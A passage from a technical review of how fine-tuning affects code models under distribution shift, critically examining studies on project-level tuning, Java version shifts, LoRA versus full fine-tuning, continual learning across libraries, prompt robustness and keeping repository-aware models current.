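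The harm from feature distortion comes from starting with a poor output layer, not from training the detector for too long. The detector's score for driver code rises throughout training, from 0 to 1.25, so stopping earlier would have made it worse. Kumar and colleagues reduced the harm by training the output layer first and the rest of the network afterwards. The mechanism applies most directly to encoders such as CodeBERT, which need a new output layer for each classification task. Models that write code usually keep the output layer from pretraining, so their first errors are smaller and the distortion is probably weaker.

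### A few examples from the right project

Arakelyan and colleagues divided JavaScript functions by folder, project and organisation, and made sure that no test organisation, project or folder appeared in the training data. The table gives CodeT5's scores for summarising functions after fine-tuning on examples from the same source as the test functions or from a random other one:

| Boundary | Same source: 8, 16, 32 examples | Other source: 8, 16, 32 examples |
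|---|---|---|
| Folder | 14.4, 16.1, 18.3 | 3.6, 4.3, 5.0 |
| Project | 12.7, 14.7, 16.8 | 4.4, 4.7, 5.8 |
| Organisation | 13.1, 16.4, 17.7 | 4.5, 5.5, 6.3 |

Eight functions from the right source helped far more than 32 from the wrong one, and scores were still rising at 32 examples. For writing functions, however, going from 8 to 32 examples from the right source added only 1.5 to 2.5 points. With eight examples on this task, functions from a random folder gave slightly better scores than functions from the right one.

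The real need for labelled data is larger than these numbers, because the researchers also set aside about 32 functions from the test source to decide which version of the model to keep. "Eight examples" therefore means eight for training and about 32 more for validation.

Codex and ChatGPT received up to eight examples in their prompts, with no change to their weights. Their results help distinguish learning the task from learning the project. When Codex wrote functions for a new project, it scored 5.7 with instructions alone, 17.5 with examples from random projects and 24.6 with examples from the new project. The random examples therefore accounted for nearly two thirds of the improvement, presumably because they showed Codex what kind of answer the test required. For summaries, random examples accounted for less than a third.

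ChatGPT gained much less. Its score for summarising functions from a new project rose from 5.5 to 9.2 with examples from that project. It often refused to answer when the input was vague, and these refusals counted as zero, which hid some of the effect of the examples.

In one experiment, fine-tuning on more data made the results worse. Arakelyan and colleagues took a CodeT5 model they had already trained on many projects and fine-tuned it further on functions from those projects that resembled the test functions, using the 4, 8 or 32 closest matches for each test function. When they trained one model for all the new organisations together, its score for summarising code fell from 18.7 with 4 matches to 18.5 with 8 and 17.4 with 32, and its score for writing functions fell from 29.5 to 29.1 and then 26.3.

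The decline could come from less relevant data rather than too much fine-tuning, because each extra match is less similar to the test function than the ones before it. Some of the retrieved functions were also near duplicates of test functions, and a small set of close matches benefits most from those.

#### Fine-tuning on a whole project

A team with a mature codebase has far more than 32 functions. In *Assessing Project-Level Fine-Tuning of ML4SE Models*, Bogomolov, Zhuravlev and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models to suggest method names, separately on each of 47 Java projects. They trained on a snapshot of each project and tested on methods that programmers added later. A random split would have let the models learn from code that did not yet exist when the test methods were written.

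The largest model in the study, CodeTransformer, has about 108 million parameters, and its earlier training included more than 15 million Java methods. Fine-tuning clearly improved it on 34 projects, clearly worsened it on two, and made no clear difference on the other 11. On the larger projects, its average F1 rose from 40.9 to 47.6. The two much smaller models also improved, but by no more than CodeTransformer in relative terms, so extensive earlier training had not removed the need for project data.

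A CodeTransformer trained from scratch on a single project did about as well as the original model, with better results on 13 projects and worse results on 18. But the model with both general and project-specific training beat the project-only version on 43 projects and never did clearly worse, so the two kinds of knowledge evidently complemented each other.

Much of the project knowledge concerned conventions. In one project, most test method names start with "should", while the original model suggested "test". Other gains came from repeated names. In about a third of the cases where fine-tuning improved CodeTransformer's suggestion, the correct name already appeared in the fine-tuning data. Learning these conventions and names helps within the project but does not make the model more robust on other projects, and Bogomolov and colleagues do not report testing the fine-tuned models on other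 projects.

The researchers chose the amount of fine-tuning by stopping when the score on a validation set was best, and that set contained older methods than the test set. They attribute the two failures to changes in the projects involved in the meantime, which meant that the best stopping point for the validation methods was not the best one for the newer code.

### From one Java version to another

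Ciniselli, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2024), in *On the Generalizability of Deep Learning-based Code Completion Across Programming Language Versions*, measured the gains and losses from a short extra round of fine-tuning. They collected methods from 784 Java repositories whose build files state the Java version. They first fine-tuned CodeT5 on Java 8 only, with 15 passes over about 3.4 million completion exercises. The model had to fill in the end of a line, a construct such as the condition of an `if`, or a block of up to three statements. They scored its completions by exact match.

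They ran the experiment twice, once with the public pretrained CodeT5 and once with the same architecture trained from scratch. Pretraining raised accuracy by nine points on average, but both models did best on Java 8 and worse on the eight other versions. The gaps ranged from 11 points (blocks in Java 5, without pretraining) to 37 points (blocks in Java 2, with pretraining). The pretrained model's accuracy still depended on the version, even though its pretraining data included several versions of Java.

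Ciniselli and colleagues then trained the Java 8 models for up to five more passes on each of the other Java versions. The sets were small, with 1,530 methods for Java 2 and 915 for Java 17. The researchers report detailed results for the model without pretraining and say the pretrained model showed a similar pattern.

The extra training on Java 2 used at most 26,000 exercises, counting repeats, compared with 51 million in the main run, but it raised accuracy on Java 2 blocks from 3% to 33%. The average gain on Java 2 over the three kinds of exercise was 31 points, and the average gain across versions was 11 points. Accuracy on Java 8, the version used in the original training, fell by an average of four points.

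The data sets for the different versions vary widely in size, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. The Java 2 set is among the smallest and produced the largest gain, probably because the model started out so bad at Java 2.

The gap between Java 8 and the other versions combines a change of version with a change of project, so it is not evidence about version alone. Each repository has one version, so the Java 2 test methods come from different repositories than the Java 8 training methods. The Java 8 test methods come from the same repositories as the training methods, because the researchers split Java 8 by method and not by project.

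Other results in the study suggest that the change of project matters. Library functions introduced after Java 8 appear in less than 1% of the test exercises, so they can explain only a small part of the decline on newer versions, as Ciniselli and colleagues acknowledge. Changes in syntax may explain some more. The extra fine-tuning used methods left over from building the test sets, which came from the same collection of repositories. Much of the gain on Java 2 could therefore come from learning the names and conventions of a few old projects, as CodeTransformer did with its 47 projects. Splitting the data by repository would show how much of the gain carries over to Java 2 projects that the model has not trained on.

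### Fine-tuning for one language or one task

A company may fine-tune a model on one language or task and then use it for others. *GenCodeSearchNet* (Diera, Dahou and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for this situation in code search. A model can be fine-tuned on 251,820 Python functions and their descriptions. It then has to find the right function among 99 distractors in Python, in five other languages, and in R scripts written mostly by researchers for statistical analysis.

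The benchmark includes a measure of how far each test set lies from the fine-tuning set. If P(t) and Q(t) are the frequencies of token t in the two sets, the total variation distance is

½ · Σ |P(t) − Q(t)|

which is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 if the sets share no tokens. The distance for code is 0.80 for R and 0.55 for JavaScript. It is also 0.54 for a Python test set in which the functions and variables have been replaced by neutral names such as `func`. By this measure, renaming identifiers is almost as large a shift as changing the language, although it leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. The distance says how different the text looks, but not how much of what the model has learned still applies.

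The baseline results come from encoders fine-tuned on the Python set and GPT models without fine-tuning. These groups also differ in size, design and pretraining, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. CodeBERT before fine-tuning is also a poor baseline because it can barely search code. It would be better to save one encoder at several points during Python fine-tuning and test each version on every language in the benchmark.

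#### Qwen2.5-Coder on Django

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning on closely related tasks. One task, LiveCodeBench, consists of self-contained contest problems. The others come from Django, a Python framework for building websites. In *generation*, the model writes a method from its description, in *completion*, it continues a half-written method, and in *repair*, it finds and fixes a broken one. Django's own tests check whether the code works.

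The 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder were fine-tuned on each Django task separately, using LoRA and three passes over 3,180 examples. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with the task used for fine-tuning in bold.

| Model | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, original | 64.1 | 60.2 | 47.4 | 28.2 |
| 32B, tuned for generation | **71.0** | 54.6 | 42.9 | 22.9 |
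| 32B, tuned for completion | 66.0 | **74.7** | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| 32B, tuned for repair | 69.1 | 56.8 | **56.3** | 25.5 |
| 7B, original | 52.9 | 51.0 | 17.8 | 15.2 |
| 7B, tuned for generation | **58.2** | 50.1 | 15.9 | 16.4 |
| 7B, tuned for completion | 19.8 | **64.1** | 1.4 | 15.0 |
| 7B, tuned for repair | 55.7 | 51.3 | **41.0** | 15.0 |

The models improved on the trained task in all six cases and got worse in 13 of the 18 other comparisons. Many of these declines are too small to mean much, since each score comes from one run on about 350 problems and has a margin of error of up to five points. If gains and declines were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 5 would occur about one time in ten. The results support the claim that gains on one task don't reliably carry over to others, but they are weaker evidence that fine-tuning generally does harm.

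The three largest declines all come from tuning for completion and are unlikely to be due to chance. A model tuned for completion learns to return only the rest of a method, while the generation and repair tests require a whole method. Shibaev and colleagues attribute the smaller model's low scores to overfitting to the output format.

The smaller model lost more than the larger one after completion tuning, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size. Both models used the same data and learning rate, but the smaller one had a batch size of 8 and the larger one 32, so the smaller model received about 1,190 updates and the larger one about 300.

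#### Models tuned for SWE-bench

Shibaev and colleagues also tested seven public models that other developers had tuned to resolve software issues. These models gained between 13 and 33 points on SWE-bench Verified, where nearly half the tasks come from Django. But their scores fell in 18 of 28 comparisons across the three Django tasks and LiveCodeBench. The Django tasks should have become easier if the tuning had improved the models' general ability to work with Django.

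All four models based on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder got slightly better at generation and worse at completion and repair. Their repair scores dropped by 5.6 to 33.4 points, even though resolving issues usually means fixing faulty code.

A tuned model can score lower without losing an ability. The test software could not run or parse the output for 47% of the Django problems that the original models solved and the tuned ones failed. The remaining failures had other causes, such as incorrect behaviour. One tuned model, SWE-agent-LM-7B, solved 5.9% of the generation problems, compared with 52.9% for the original. It often wrapped its answer in markers used for an agent's tool calls.

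With the agent software and ten steps per problem, the tuned model solved 24.5% of the problems and the original solved none. Neither result alone shows which model has learned more about Django. A fair comparison should test both models in each format and count formatting failures separately from wrong code.

The evidence from 2026 therefore confirms that fine-tuning can specialise a model very narrowly, even when the model is larger and newer than CodeT5. Even a change of task within the same repository erased the gains. But Shibaev and colleagues compared each original model with only one tuned version, so they can't say whether one pass would have been better than three.

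### When the model already knows the fine-tuning data

More fine-tuning examples may add little if the model has already learned them in pretraining. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck* that such examples can also trap the model in a poor solution, a problem they call the *memorization barrier*.

They estimated memorisation with Min-K% Prob, which averages −ln p over the least likely 20% of the tokens in an example, where p is the probability the model gave each token. If an example has ten tokens and the two least likely have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the result is about 1.04. A low value means that the model gave even the least likely tokens fairly high probabilities.

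Wang and colleagues measured this on two sets of fine-tuning data. One, OriGen, contains 222,075 examples in Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The values before fine-tuning already overlapped substantially with those after it, and were much lower than those for a set of invented author biographies, which the models could not have memorised.

The comparison with biographies is not very convincing. Code repeats keywords, brackets and variable names, so a model can often predict a program without having memorised it. Newly written Verilog would be a better reference, because without it the measure can't separate memorised examples from ones that are easy to predict.

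The main evidence comes from removing the examples with the lowest values. Removing the lowest 10% of OriGen noticeably raised pass@1 for DeepSeek-Coder, a model with about seven billion parameters. The best share to remove for DeepSeek-Coder was 10% for pass@1 but 30% for pass@5. For a CodeLlama model of similar size, it was about 20%.

These results do have a peak, since fine-tuning on less data worked better than fine-tuning on all of it. But the study removed examples because they were predictable, so it changed the composition of the data as well as the amount. Wang and colleagues don't report removing the same number of examples at random, which would show whether the choice of examples matters. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that easy examples use up training time and teach the model little.

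The proposed remedy keeps all the fine-tuning examples and adds a penalty to the loss. The penalty limits how much detail about the input one of the model's middle layers can carry, while rewarding information that helps predict the answer. On the human-written part of the Verilog test, DeepSeek-Coder solved 34.6% of the problems before fine-tuning, 42.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 52.0% with the penalty. This large improvement does not prove that memorisation was the cause, because a penalty of this kind can reduce overfitting in general.

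Ordinary fine-tuning also made the model less reliable when its output was more random. At a temperature of 0.6, the model solved 19.0% of problems in all five of five attempts before ordinary fine-tuning and 12.9% after it. The fine-tuned model beat the original on this kind of measure only at the lowest temperature, 0.2, so the choice of temperature can determine whether fine-tuning appears to help or harm. All these tests use Verilog, the language of the fine-tuning data, so they provide little evidence about losses in other languages.

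### Is there an optimum?

To find an optimal amount of fine-tuning, researchers need to compare several amounts and measure both the gains and the losses. No code study in this section does this.

| Study | What changed | Amounts compared | Test for losses on other code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arakelyan and colleagues | Examples from the test source | 8, 16, 32 | No |
| Arakelyan and colleagues | Similar functions retrieved from elsewhere | 4, 8, 32 per test function | No |
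| Wang and colleagues | Share of predictable examples removed | Several, from 0% to 40% | No |
| Bogomolov and colleagues | Training on the project | With and without | No |
| Ciniselli and colleagues | Extra training on a Java version | With and without | Yes, on Java 8 |
| Shibaev and colleagues | Training on one task | With and without | Yes, on other tasks |
| Diera and colleagues | Training on Python | One amount | Yes, on other languages |

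Comparing two amounts of fine-tuning can show that it helped in some ways and hurt in others, but not how the score changes between those amounts. Where researchers compared several amounts, the score rose with more examples from the right source and fell only when the kind of example changed along with the number.

Research on catastrophic overtraining in models of ordinary text gives better evidence of a trade-off. In those models, the damage from fine-tuning grew with both the learning rate and the length of pretraining, so the best fine-tuning setting for one base model may be wrong for its successor. It is reasonable to expect code models to behave similarly, but nobody has measured the point at which more fine-tuning starts to hurt performance under a shift between projects or library versions.

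There may be no single optimum to find, because the best amount depends on what the team will use the model for. Suppose a share s of its work involves the new kind of code, where fine-tuning gains G points, and the rest involves the old kind, where it loses C points. The average change is

s · G − (1 − s) · C

which is positive when s is greater than C / (G + C). In the Java study, the average gain on Java 2 was 31 points. If the cost there equals the four-point average across versions, the extra training pays off once Java 2 makes up more than 11% of the work. With the average gain of 11 points, the threshold is 27%. A team that can keep both models and choose between them for each project avoids the trade-off altogether.

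Ciniselli and colleagues saved their models every 50,000 updates, which produced 85 checkpoints over the main training run, but they chose between them by accuracy on Java 8 alone. That accuracy was still rising slowly near the end. Testing the same 85 checkpoints on Java 2 and Java 17 would provide the missing curve and show whether accuracy on those versions had peaked much earlier.

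## Ways of fine-tuning that preserve earlier abilities

Fine-tuning on new code can make a model worse at tasks it could do before. The loss may depend on how much the model learns, in which case a method that forgets less would also learn less. Or it may depend on how the model learns, because two methods can reach the same score on the new data through different changes to the weights, and some changes may do more damage than others. Comparing models that do equally well on the fine-tuning task can help separate these explanations. If only the amount of learning matters, their performance on earlier tasks should have dropped by about the same amount.

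### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and learns an addition to it:

tuned weights = W + (α / r) · BA

W is an m × n matrix, B is m × r, A is r × n, and α is a fixed scaling factor. The rank r is small, so LoRA trains far fewer numbers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, it trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model.

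LoRA's rank limits how many independent directions the change to a weight matrix can have, but not how large the change can be. LoRA therefore differs from stopping full fine-tuning early.

In *SimSCOOD*, Hajipour, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on writing code from a description and on repairing faulty code. In each experiment, they withheld about 3% of the fine-tuning examples, all sharing some property, and tested the model on programs with that property. In some experiments, they withheld programs whose lengths fell in the middle or at one end of the range. In others, they withheld programs containing a particular language element, such as `true`. For shifts in meaning, they used a pretrained encoder to sort the programs into 35 clusters and withheld one cluster at a time.

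The table gives exact match on programs from the withheld region, as a percentage of what the model achieves on such programs when fine-tuned on all the data. This keeps a region that is simply difficult from looking like a failure to generalise. Where two numbers appear, the first is for full fine-tuning and the second for LoRA. Full fine-tuning of Code Llama, which has 13 billion parameters, would have taken too much compute.

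| Task and model | Middle lengths | Extreme lengths | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, CodeT5 | 54, 67 | 0, 25 | 16, 35 | 32, 51 |
| Writing, CodeT5+ | 50, 71 | 5, 26 | 48, 69 | 40, 56 |
| Writing, Code Llama | LoRA: 72 | LoRA: 24 | LoRA: 65 | LoRA: 57 |
| Repair, GraphCodeBERT | 83, 88 | 38, 74 | 1, 2 | 60, 69 |
| Repair, CodeT5 | 84, 87 | 49, 62 | 10, 29 | 77, 79 |
| Repair, CodeT5+ | 81, 83 | 73, 82 | 21, 37 | 74, 79 |
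| Repair, Code Llama | LoRA: 82 | LoRA: 58 | LoRA: 44 | LoRA: 70 |

LoRA did better in all 20 comparisons, by 1 to 37 points. With no data withheld, the two methods' exact match scores on the full test set differed by less than one point for every model. LoRA scored at most half a point lower, so its advantage on the withheld programs can't come from learning the task less well.

These programs are out-of-distribution only relative to the fine-tuning data. `true` almost certainly appeared many times in the pretraining data, so the experiment mainly tests how much pretrained knowledge remains usable. Models tuned with LoRA also produced the withheld language elements more often. Hajipour and colleagues note that this can be a disadvantage, because a model that retains more of its old knowledge may also keep generating deprecated functions.

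The individual percentages are rough. Each region covers only a small part of the test set, and even with all the data, the models exactly matched the reference answer in 11% to 28% of cases overall, so a region's score may depend on a handful of programs. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than the size of any one difference.

Adding relevant data usually helped more than changing the fine-tuning method. Hajipour and colleagues put back half the withheld examples, about 1.5% of the fine-tuning set, and full fine-tuning with them beat LoRA without them in 14 of 20 comparisons. When CodeT5 had to write code with a withheld language element, restoring these examples raised its score under full fine-tuning from 16% to 94%.

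### Does LoRA forget less because it learns less?

LoRA may have a drawback that exact match on short tasks does not reveal. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which LoRA performed worse than full fine-tuning on code generation. In one of those comparisons, by Biderman and colleagues, LoRA also forgot less after training on code or mathematics. Those results alone would be consistent with LoRA forgetting less because it learns less.

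Shuttleworth and colleagues tested this idea with the text model RoBERTa. They fine-tuned it on six classification tasks with both methods and then measured how well it still predicted a sample of its pretraining text. Full fine-tuning made these predictions worse than the other method did on every task. Because both methods had reached equivalent accuracy on the tasks, the amount learned can't explain the difference.

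LoRA's settings also affected how much the model forgot. Fixing α at 8 gave the same accuracy on the new tasks as setting it to twice the rank, but caused much more forgetting. At high learning rates, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning.

To see what LoRA changes, Shuttleworth and colleagues split each weight matrix into simple parts, using a standard method called singular value decomposition:

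W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part of a weight matrix's singular value decomposition maps one direction in the layer's input, vᵢ, to one direction in its output, uᵢ, scaled by σᵢ. After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions still closely matched those of the pretrained model, but after LoRA at low and moderate ranks, some of the strongest directions did not resemble any of the pretrained ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these *intruder dimensions*.

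They then weakened the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix without retraining the model. In a LLaMA2-7B model tuned on mathematics, reducing these dimensions to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening pretrained directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause forgetting in models tuned with LoRA, and that weakening them does little harm to performance on the new task.

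Intruder dimensions explain why some LoRA models forget more than others, but not why LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, since full fine-tuning produces almost none of them.

Intruder dimensions may also explain why LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on a sequence of tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next task. Performance on earlier tasks declined faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning at every LoRA rank they tried, and fastest at low ranks. Each task had added its own intruder dimensions. A team that tunes a model for several projects could avoid this build-up by keeping a separate LoRA update for each project.

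These measurements of forgetting use natural-language tasks, so they don't show how much LoRA would preserve under a shift between projects or library versions. They also cover only supervised training. Reinforcement learning rewards programs the model wrote itself, so it might disturb earlier abilities less than training on unfamiliar examples does. A fair test would train models with each method until they reach the same score on the trained task, then compare them on coding tasks from another source.

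### Freezing the whole encoder

A stricter way to protect pretrained knowledge is to freeze the entire network and train only a new output layer. This prevents feature distortion, but the output layer can use only the features learned in pretraining.

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) tested frozen encoders on images and ordinary text from different periods. One task was to classify a century of American school portraits as male or female. Convolutional networks trained on the portraits reached nearly 93% accuracy on photographs from the training period, but lost about 14 points on later ones. Frozen pretrained encoders lost only 8 to 10 points, but their starting accuracy was lower.

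The frozen encoders were also steadier but less accurate at predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews. Their error was at least 0.806 on reviews from the training period and rose by at least 0.043 on later reviews, to 0.849 or more. The recurrent networks, which declined most, still had a lower error of about 0.824 on later reviews. Holzinger and Colletti found that the ranking could reverse far enough into the future, but on average the steadier models did not predict future reviews better.

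Freezing the encoder gave no advantage in sorting scientific abstracts by subject. Most models lost about three points over time, but two of the frozen encoders lost around seven.

The study did not include fine-tuned versions of the same encoders, so it can't show how much of the stability comes from freezing. The text models trained for comparison also used word representations from a frozen RoBERTa. For code, freezing every layer would probably hurt performance substantially, since CodeBERT did much worse when Shi, Wang and colleagues froze most of its layers.

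### Learning one library after another

New libraries keep appearing, so a code model may need several rounds of fine-tuning. Weyssow and colleagues studied this with the two small models they had pretrained without certain Java interfaces. They divided the withheld interfaces into five groups of ten: general utilities, security, Android, the Spring web framework, and Google's Guava library. The models had to predict either the name of the next call or the whole call, including its parameters.

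Before any fine-tuning, the decoder named 72.9% of calls correctly in ordinary Java methods and 40.8% in methods using the withheld interfaces. Among the withheld interfaces, accuracy ranged from 23.8% on Android to 53.7% on security. The methods using withheld interfaces could also be harder to predict, which would explain some of their lower accuracy. Weyssow and colleagues did not test this by pretraining a matching model with the interfaces included.

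They then fine-tuned each model on the five groups in turn. This gave the decoder useful gains, most of which it later lost:

| Calls named correctly by the decoder | General utilities | Security |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining only | 49.9% | 53.7% |
| After fine-tuning on this group | 57.4% | 60.9% |
| After fine-tuning on all later groups | 51.7% | 54.2% |

Later training therefore erased about three quarters of the gain on general utilities and over nine tenths of the gain on security. The encoder forgot faster, with its accuracy on security falling from 58.4% to 32.9% after fine-tuning on Android alone. Weyssow and colleagues had expected the encoder to be less stable because it started fine-tuning with a new, untrained output layer.

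#### Replay and penalties

They compared two kinds of remedy. *Replay* mixes stored examples from earlier groups into each new round of training. One version stored only 200 examples, while the other, called cumulative fine-tuning, kept them all. *Regularisation* instead adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier data:

loss on new data + λ · Σ Ωₖ(θₖ − θₖ,old)²

Here Ωₖ estimates the importance of weight k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weyssow and colleagues tried three such methods, EWC, SI and RWalk, which estimate importance differently.

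The table shows the results for predicting whole calls. Forgetting is the number of points the model lost on a group between the round that introduced it and the end of the sequence, averaged over the first four groups. The score on Guava, the last group, shows how well the model still learns new material.

| Method | Decoder: forgetting | Decoder: Guava | Encoder: forgetting | Encoder: Guava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
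| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10.6 | 44.9 | 13.4 | 25.7 |
| EWC | 10.6 | 45.7 | 13.2 | 28.7 |
| SI | 5.0 | 43.1 | 4.3 | 21.3 |
| RWalk | 3.8 | 41.2 | 8.2 | 24.2 |
| Replay, 200 examples | 8.3 | 43.7 | 11.3 | 26.5 |
| Cumulative fine-tuning | −4.5 | 31.4 | −2.7 | 18.4 |

RWalk removed nearly two thirds of the decoder's forgetting but lowered its score on Guava by 3.7 points. SI removed about two thirds of the encoder's forgetting but lowered its score by 4.4 points. EWC hardly reduced forgetting at all. Replay reduced forgetting less than SI or RWalk did, but the 200 examples it stored were under 0.2% of the earlier training data by the last round, so a larger store might have worked better.

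Cumulative fine-tuning has negative forgetting because scores on earlier groups improved as training went on. But its decoder barely improved on Guava, scoring 31.4% compared with 30.7% before any fine-tuning. Guava made up about a tenth of the training data by then, and Weyssow and colleagues suspect that the growing store of old examples left the model unable to adapt.

The forgetting score can make such a method look better than it is. It compares a model with its own earlier result, so a model that learns a group badly at first has little accuracy to lose and more room to improve later. Weyssow and colleagues also averaged each group's score over the round that introduced it and every later round. For the decoder, the mean of these averages across the five groups was between 39.7% and 40.6% for ordinary fine-tuning, small-store replay and all three penalties, and 37.2% for cumulative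 fine-tuning. By this measure, the remedies mostly raised the decoder's accuracy on old libraries while lowering it on new ones. For the encoder, every remedy raised the mean, and cumulative fine-tuning raised it most, from 23.4% to 26.3%.

The right choice therefore depends on how often a team still needs the older libraries. The experiment used only small models and one ordering of the groups, and it did not measure forgetting on the ordinary Java code used for pretraining.

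### Fine-tuning on prompts with errors

A team can also try to prepare a model for a particular shift by including examples of it in the fine-tuning data. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, did this for changes in prompt wording. They introduced typos, synonyms and rephrased sentences into about 30,000 programming instructions, then compared models fine-tuned on the edited instructions with models fine-tuned on the originals.

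The models had between one and seven billion parameters. The table shows averages over six of them on 161 HumanEval problems, counting CodeLlama-7B at two numerical precisions as two models.

| | Original prompts solved | Edited prompts solved | Mean relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Fine-tuned on original instructions | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
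| Fine-tuned on edited instructions | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

The models with low scores on the original prompts lowered the average degradation of 78.2%, even though dividing by a low score can inflate a relative loss. Five of the six models solved between 3.0% and 4.7% of the edited prompts, regardless of how well they did on the originals, so a higher original score meant a larger relative loss. CodeGen-2B fell from 14.3% to 4.7%, a degradation of 67%, while CodeLlama-7B fell from about 29% to 3%, a degradation of 89%.

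Nearly all the models dropped to about 3%, or five problems. This needs explaining, because changes in wording don't usually lower scores this much. In ReCode, CodeGen-16B-mono kept 42% of its score even though it had to solve every edited version of a problem.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average on edited prompts from 6.2% to 26.3%, without deliberately adding any errors to the training data. Before fine-tuning, the models may therefore have failed mainly because they answered in the wrong form, for example by continuing the text instead of writing a complete function. Checking how many of their answers ran would help test this explanation. Until then, 78.2% is a poor estimate of how much typos and paraphrases impair a model's ability to program.

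The extra benefit of training on edited instructions is small. This training raised the score on edited prompts by half a point, less than one problem out of 161, and lowered the score on original prompts by a full point. Both changes reduce relative degradation. Based on the average scores, about two thirds of the apparent gain in robustness comes from the lower score on original prompts. One version of CodeLlama also accounts for much of the difference. Without it, mean degradation falls only from 9.7% to 7.6%.

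After training on edited instructions, the four models tuned with LoRA all solved slightly more edited prompts, while the two fully fine-tuned models solved fewer. But those two are also the smallest, so model size could explain some or all of the difference.

Liu and colleagues found the best balance when 50% to 70% of the training instructions contained edits. Training on typos or synonyms improved robustness significantly, but training on rephrased sentences did not. These results don't show whether training on edited instructions also helps when the code itself changes, as it does with a new project or library.

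### Retraining, incremental fine-tuning or a longer prompt

A repository changes every day, and a model that has learned its structure soon goes out of date. Sharma, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping Code-Aware LLMs Fresh*, compared three ways to update such a model:

- retraining it on the latest version of the repository, which meant training a new set of added matrices and not repeating the original pretraining
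- incremental fine-tuning, which continues from the old model with examples based on recent changes
- leaving the weights alone and adding short descriptions of relevant changes to the prompt.

The task was to name the files a developer should open to answer a question. "Old" questions concern files that stayed the same, and "new" ones concern files that were added or modified. The table gives the percentage of correct files found, first for old questions and then for new ones. The incremental versions in the table used only new examples.

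| Method | Flask, 100 commits | Poetry, 100 commits | pandas, 15 commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, no update | 54.3, 49.2 | 54, 30 | 42.0, 30.2 |
| Incremental fine-tuning | 56.1, 52.3 | 53, 36 | 34.5, 29.2 |
| Changes in the prompt | not compared | 34, 42 | 31.0, 83.0 |
| Retraining | 57.3, 57.8 | 50, 35 | not compared |

Sharma and colleagues describe retraining as the upper limit for accuracy on new code. It was the best of the methods compared on Flask, but on Poetry it scored 35% on new questions, while the prompt scored 42%. Incremental fine-tuning differed from retraining by only one question out of 100 on Poetry.

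Incremental fine-tuning on a 15-commit pandas update did not beat the old model on new questions, and did worse on old ones, with any of the data mixtures and training schedules tried. Adding the changes to the prompt raised accuracy on new questions from 30% to 83%.

That result may exaggerate the benefit of the prompt. Sharma and colleagues generated many of their new training questions from summaries of the changes and instructed the question writer to name a changed function or class. If they wrote the test questions the same way, a matching summary in the prompt would almost give away the answer. The prompt may help less with questions from developers, which are often vaguer.

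Adding changes to the prompt also lowered accuracy on old questions, by 20 points on Poetry and 11 on pandas. As the pandas update grew from 15 commits to 40, accuracy on old questions fell further, from 31% to 21%. A model can do worse on familiar material even when its weights haven't changed, presumably because the added information interferes with its answers. The loss is easy to reverse by removing the summaries, but the system has to identify which questions concern recent changes and still need them. Longer prompts also make every answer slower and more expensive.

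Mixing old examples into incremental fine-tuning gave inconsistent results. On a small Flask update of about ten commits, a model trained on 96 new examples and 192 old ones answered 23 of 24 new questions correctly, up from 13 before the update. With only 96 old examples, it answered 7 correctly, and its accuracy on old questions fell from 48% to 12.5%. Because the model did worse on both kinds of question, this looks more like a failed training run than a trade-off between old and new. On the larger Flask and Poetry updates, training on new examples alone worked best for new questions.

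Accuracy also depended on how the researchers built the new examples. On Flask, where most changes affected behaviour within files, training on questions based on whole files gave 64% accuracy on new questions, against 52% for questions based on summaries of the changes. On Poetry, where many files had moved or disappeared, the questions based on summaries gave higher accuracy, at 36% against 30%.

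Even after successful incremental fine-tuning, the Poetry model still predicted old file paths. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 100 questions whose answers were all files that had since been renamed or deleted, and 78% of its predictions used the old paths. Their main scores understate this problem because they count an old name as correct if the file still exists under a new one. This is a fair way to measure whether the model can identify the relevant file, but a coding agent that tries to open the old path will get an error. For renamed files, a lookup table built from the repository's history fixes the error without any training.

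## Testing whether the model has seen the shifted data

A model that does well on new code may already have trained on that code. Contamination, where test items or near copies of them appear in a model's training data, becomes more likely as pretraining sets get larger and newer. A larger set includes more of the public code that researchers use to build tests. A newer set also includes tests released after the previous model, often with worked solutions. A contaminated model can score well on both the ordinary and the shifted test, so it has a small drop and high retention and looks robust.

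Suppose a benchmark for a new library version comes out in 2023. A model with a 2022 cutoff solves 40% of it, and its successor, with a 2025 cutoff, solves 70%. The gain may come partly from knowledge of the library, which helps with any task that uses it, and partly from having seen the benchmark's answers, which helps only on the benchmark. We can't tell from the two scores how large each part is.

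### Searching for duplicates

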